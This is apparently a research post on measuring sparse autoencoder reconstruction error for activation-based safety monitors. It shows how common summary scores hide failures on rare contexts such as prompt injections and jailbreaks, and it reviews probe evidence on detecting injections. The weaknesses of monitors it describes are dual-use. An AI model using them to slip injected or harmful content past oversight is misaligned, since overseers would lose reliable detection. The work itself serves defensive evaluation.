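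Reconstruction error can rise sharply on attack inputs in a system built to detect them. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the largest error on one set of safe inputs was generally below the smallest error in many of the attack sets. But the paper's autoencoder was not sparse, so the result may not hold for a general-purpose SAE.

Template tokens may sometimes also be attention sinks. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies them as the dominant sinks in image generators that use a language model to process the prompt. However, sinks do not always have high norms, and most SAE studies examine different models.

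### One token in 100,000

The norms are unknown, so we test the two main scores under both assumptions. Suppose a context makes up one token in 100,000 and the SAE has an error ratio of 0.2 on ordinary tokens. Total failure means the ratio in the context is 1 instead of 0.2. "High norm" means 100 times the ordinary distance from the mean. Two of the rows also include one well-reconstructed sink token of that size per 1,000 tokens.

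| Norm in the context | Sink tokens elsewhere | Rise in pooled error ratio | Rise in mean per-token error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.000008 | 0.000008 |
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.000008 |
| High | None | 0.073 | 0.000008 |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.000008 |

Neither score reveals the failure if the affected tokens have ordinary norm. If they have high norm, the pooled score reveals it clearly when there are no other high-norm tokens. When there are others, the ratio rises from about 0.020 to 0.027, which a researcher could easily attribute to sampling error or a slightly worse SAE.

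Errors in a rare context noticeably change the mean per-token ratio only if they are enormous, as when an SAE adds a full-sized spike to a token that shouldn't have one. If that happened on each of these tokens at ordinary norm, the mean would rise by 0.1. The pooled ratio would rise by only 0.009 with sink tokens elsewhere.

The pooled ratio is still useful for measuring the share of the total variance that an SAE has missed, and the mean per-token ratio for measuring the typical error on an arbitrary token. The pooled ratio is also more stable when some denominators are close to zero. Qiao (2002), in *Ratio Estimators in Agricultural Research*, simulated a case where the true ratio of two means was 2. Over 200 samples, the pooled formula averaged 2.01 and the plain average of ratios was −3.43. This example exaggerates the instability for SAEs, because Qiao's denominators could be negative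 and squared distances can't be.

### Scoring a context separately

A more direct approach is to label the tokens in the context and score only those. Total failure then gives a ratio of 1, no matter how rare the context is.

The score should come with the number of examples and a confidence interval. Suppose the mean ratio over 100 independent examples is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval is about 0.27 to 0.33, which is good evidence that the SAE does worse here than on ordinary tokens. With only four examples, the interval would be about 0.06 to 0.54, and the same average would be very weak evidence. The interval should be computed by resampling whole injections or documents, not single tokens.

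Even if the SAE reconstructs 100 out of 100 examples from the context well, its true failure rate in that context could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

The researcher also needs harmless text in the same format for comparison. Smith and colleagues found that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark detector, because only the harmless set contained questions. Differences like this could also affect reconstruction error, and a researcher might mistake their effect for that of harmful content.

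#### Dividing by the wrong variance

Scoring by norm works the same way. The researcher sorts tokens into bands, such as ordinary and high-norm, and reports a ratio, count and interval for each. But the choice of denominator can change the result completely.

Suppose that high-norm tokens lie 100 units from the mean of the ordinary tokens but only 1 unit from their own mean, and that the SAE's error on each has length 10. The explained variance for the same reconstructions then depends on which mean is used. With the ordinary mean, the ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean is 100/10,000, so explained variance is 99%. With the high-norm tokens' own mean, the ratio is 100/1, so explained variance is −9,900%.

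This concern is realistic because Sun and colleagues found that massive activations produce nearly constant vectors. Naihin and Stambler's score of −183.5 for their highest-norm quarter also used the variance within that quarter. Such a ratio is useful if the small differences between high-norm tokens carry information that a monitor needs, but it is misleading as a general measure of reconstruction quality. A test set made from a few prompt templates can have the same problem, since its activations may be very similar. Activations at a start marker have no variance at all.

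Scores for different bands and contexts are easier to compare if the researcher measures them all from the mean of the ordinary tokens. The researcher can report the variance within each band next to these scores.

A good score in the right context doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction preserves the important information. Suppose the difference between an injected instruction and a harmless one accounts for 1% of the squared distance. If the SAE loses all of that 1% and has a ratio of 0.2 on everything else, the overall ratio rises only from 0.2 to 0.208. A probe trained to detect injections would be a much better test of whether the reconstruction preserves that difference.

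### Percentiles, worst cases and logarithms

Percentiles of the per-token ratios are useful when labels are unavailable, but they can miss rare failures. The median describes the typical token and is largely unaffected by a few extreme ratios, while the 99th percentile is the ratio that the worst 1% of tokens exceed. A context that makes up one token in 100,000 has almost no effect on the 99th percentile. The 99.999th percentile might reveal it, but only two tokens in a sample of 200,000 lie above that point.

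Unlike a percentile, the mean of the worst 1% depends on the size of the worst errors. If the worst 1,000 of 100,000 tokens have an average error ratio of 0.6, one total failure with a ratio of 1 raises that average by less than 0.001. If the failure displaces a token with a ratio of 0.5, the worst-1% mean is about 60 times more sensitive to it than the overall mean, but the change is still far too small to notice. Ranking tokens by squared error instead of error ratio would make the problem worse in a model where nearly 1% of tokens have high norms, since those tokens could fill almost the whole group.

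The list of worst tokens is more useful than their average. If every token from a context falls in the worst 1%, that context is 100 times as common on the list as in the full text. A researcher who reads a sample of the list might notice a pattern, but if only one in every 1,000 tokens on the list comes from that context, the sample would have to be large.

#### Averaging logarithms

Another option is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios and converts the result back. This prevents a few huge ratios from dominating, but it also makes rare failures even harder to see. Total failure on one token in 100,000 multiplies the geometric mean by only 1.000016. Very good reconstructions can also cancel very bad ones. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0.02 and half have a ratio of 2, the geometric mean is 0.2, although the SAE does worse than predicting the mean activation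 on half the tokens.

Logarithms work best for comparing two SAEs on the same tokens. For SAEs A and B,

log(E_A / D) − log(E_B / D) = log(E_A / E_B)

The denominator cancels, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a reference point for measuring distances. An average difference of log 2 means A typically has twice B's squared error.

Speech engineers have averaged log ratios for decades. The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio divides the total energy of a recording by the total energy of the error, so loud passages dominate and a codec can damage quiet consonants with little effect on the score. Segmental signal-to-noise ratio computes the ratio in decibels, a logarithmic unit, for each frame of roughly 20 milliseconds and averages the results. Near-silent frames can produce extreme values, so engineers commonly drop them or limit each frame's score to a fixed range. This limit also caps the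 penalty for a frame that the codec has ruined.

#### A similar dispute about citations

Researchers who measure scientific impact had a similar argument. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University used to divide a group's total citations by the total expected for papers of the same field, year and type. In 2010, Tobias Opthof and Loet Leydesdorff argued that the centre should calculate this ratio for each paper and then average the ratios, because the pooled formula gave more weight to papers in fields with many citations. Ludo Waltman and colleagues at the centre proposed a new indicator in 2011 that did this.

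The centre made the change so that a paper in a field with few citations would count as much as any other. That choice depends on what the score is for, and SAE researchers have to make a similar one about tokens, but giving every token the same weight doesn't solve the problem of rare contexts. The centre's later university rankings also emphasized the share of papers among the 10% most cited in their field, which is closer to a percentile score than to either average.

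The table compares the summaries on a context that makes up one token in 100,000 at ordinary norm:

| Summary | Best use | Does it reveal total failure in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled error ratio | Share of total variance missed; failures on high-norm tokens | No |
| Mean per-token error ratio | Expected error on a random token; invented spikes | No |
| 99th percentile | Failures on more than 1% of tokens | No |
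| Mean of the worst 1% | Severity of errors on the hardest tokens | No |
| Mean log ratio | Typical proportional difference between two SAEs | No |
| Score for the labeled context | A known kind of context | Yes, with enough examples |

### Finding enough examples

If instances occur once per 100,000 tokens, a researcher needs 10 million tokens to see 100 of them on average, and 11.7 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least 100. Many evaluations are much smaller. A sample of 200,000 tokens, the size that Delisle and Tan used to compare models, would contain two instances on average and none about 14% of the time. The 2.1 million tokens behind Gemma Scope 2's metrics would contain about 21.

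Even these figures are optimistic if the tokens come in clusters. If each injection is 20 tokens long, 100 tokens come from only five injections, and seeing 100 separate injections would take about 200 million tokens.

Deliberate oversampling takes far less compute. The researcher could collect 100 documents that contain injections, 100 harmless documents in the same format, and 200,000 tokens of ordinary text. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the language model has to process 400,000 tokens instead of 200 million.

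The score for the context needs no reweighting, but an overall average does. Suppose that the SAE fails completely on the 2,000 injected tokens and has a ratio of 0.2 on the 200,000 ordinary ones. A plain average over these tokens is 0.208, because injections are now about 1% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of real text gives the correct figure:

0.99999 × 0.2 + 0.00001 × 1 = 0.200008

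The stratified sampling formula for a pooled ratio uses the same weights. Either way, the correct overall score again hides the failure, so the context still needs a separate score.

The main weakness of oversampling is that the collected examples may not resemble those the monitor will process in use. A keyword filter that finds half of the injections probably finds the more obvious half. The rest then make up about one in 200,000 of the remaining tokens, so a person who checked 100,000 of those at random would find 0.5 on average. The researcher can compare examples from several independent sources, but cannot easily confirm that the sample is representative.

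#### Noisy averages for rare tokens

Scoring every token type and looking for the worst can mislead, because averages over a few occurrences are very noisy, so rare tokens tend to fill both ends of the ranking. Gurnee's experiment compared the effects of SAE errors and random errors on GPT-2's predictions. The 20 tokens with the largest average gap between the two seemed to be mostly rare, and a natural explanation was that the model knew little about them. But the correlation between a token's frequency and the gap was approximately zero.

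Suppose 10,000 token types all have the same true average error and each appears four times. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.5. The 20 highest averages would typically be at least 1.4 above the true value, even though no token type is harder than another. Requiring each token type to occur a minimum number of times reduces this problem, and checking the apparent worst cases on a second sample can show whether they are real.

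### Does better reconstruction mean better monitoring?

Smith and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared probes trained on the original activations with probes trained on SAE reconstructions of those activations. They probably scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as they did for their other probes. AUROC is the same ranking probability that chanind-goodfire used to score classifiers.

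| SAE | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on new datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstructions kept nearly all the information the probe used. On new kinds of prompts, they lost 27 times as much with the original SAE and 16 times as much with the fine-tuned one. A probe on the raw activations scored about 0.999 on the new prompts, so the activations contained information about harmful intent. This is strong evidence for testing reconstructions on unfamiliar attacks, though it covers one task in one model.

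They also found that probes restricted to a few SAE features generalized worse than probes on the full activations. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations completely, since even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalize better. His objection is reasonable for those probes, but it applies less to the comparison of raw and reconstructed activations, which directly measures whether usable information is missing.

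Good reconstruction isn't sufficient, however. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, four SAE designs had similar scores on Gemma-2-2B, with explained variances from 0.70 to 0.73 and mean cosine similarities of 0.88 or 0.89. The researchers then replayed records of an AI agent at work, some containing prompt injections, and trained probes to detect the injections. They used only failed attacks, so the probes couldn't rely on the agent's malicious actions.

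Standard SAE features gave some of the strongest signals at the end of the untrusted text. When the researchers applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later, accuracy fell toward chance. A small group of slowly changing features in the new design retained the signal better. Those features carry information forward from earlier tokens, whereas standard SAEs process each token separately, so the difference probably comes from memory rather than reconstruction quality. The reconstruction scores came from general documents, so they don't show how well any SAE reconstructed the injected text.

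A monitor also needs features whose meanings stay the same across SAE training runs. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of feature activations to GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The content error ratio barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387, so even a reconstruction score that excludes PC1 could not have revealed the difference.

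#### Evidence from benchmarks

Karvonen and colleagues compared five SAE designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction, and found that the designs often scored similarly on the other SAEBench metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which had slightly worse reconstruction for a given number of active features, did best on five of eight metrics. This suggests that a small improvement in reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE is more useful.

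The benchmark may be part of the problem. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE to see how much the results varied by chance. The set of 113 classification tasks was the most reliable test. When the classifier used five features, a difference of 0.008 between two single runs was enough to be meaningful. For one version of Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which removes features to see whether only the intended classifier gets worse, the threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Scores on some versions of TPP and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which tests whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, also fell during training. The Matryoshka SAEs' top scores on TPP and SCR are therefore weak evidence.

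Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four SAEs. Of those seven, four measured reconstruction, two came from the large classification test and one came from RAVEL. Squared error separated the SAEs most clearly and consistently, but a metric can do that without measuring what a monitor needs. Rankings by different metrics agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (average correlation 0.44) and hardly at all when they were similar (0.08). Since many of the metrics are noisy, the low agreement doesn't prove that reconstruction is unrelated to usefulness.

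An experiment on synthetic data is more relevant to rare contexts. Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with room for only 4,096. For common features, SAEs that recovered the known features more accurately also did better when a classifier could use only one SAE feature, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.01 for the rarer features that the SAEs had no room for, which Chanin included as a control and expected to show no relationship. The result also illustrates a risk for monitoring, because an SAE can represent common concepts better without becoming more useful for detecting a rare one.

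A stronger test would measure reconstruction error in the safety-relevant context for many SAEs and check whether that error predicts how well monitors work there. Until someone does this, a reconstruction score can help find possible problems but can't replace testing the monitor.

### What to report

- The exact formula, the point from which distances are measured, and which tokens the evaluation leaves out.
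- Pooled and mean per-token error ratios, separately for ordinary and high-norm tokens, with the norm cutoff and the number of tokens in each group.
- The median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the per-token error ratios.
- For each safety-relevant context, the error ratio with a 95% interval, the number of tokens and separate examples, and their typical norm relative to ordinary tokens.
- The same figures for harmless text in the same format.
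- How the researchers found the examples, and how common they estimate the context to be in real use.
- The splice cost in the context and at the positions that follow it.
- The performance of a probe on original and reconstructed activations, including on kinds of examples that it did not train on.
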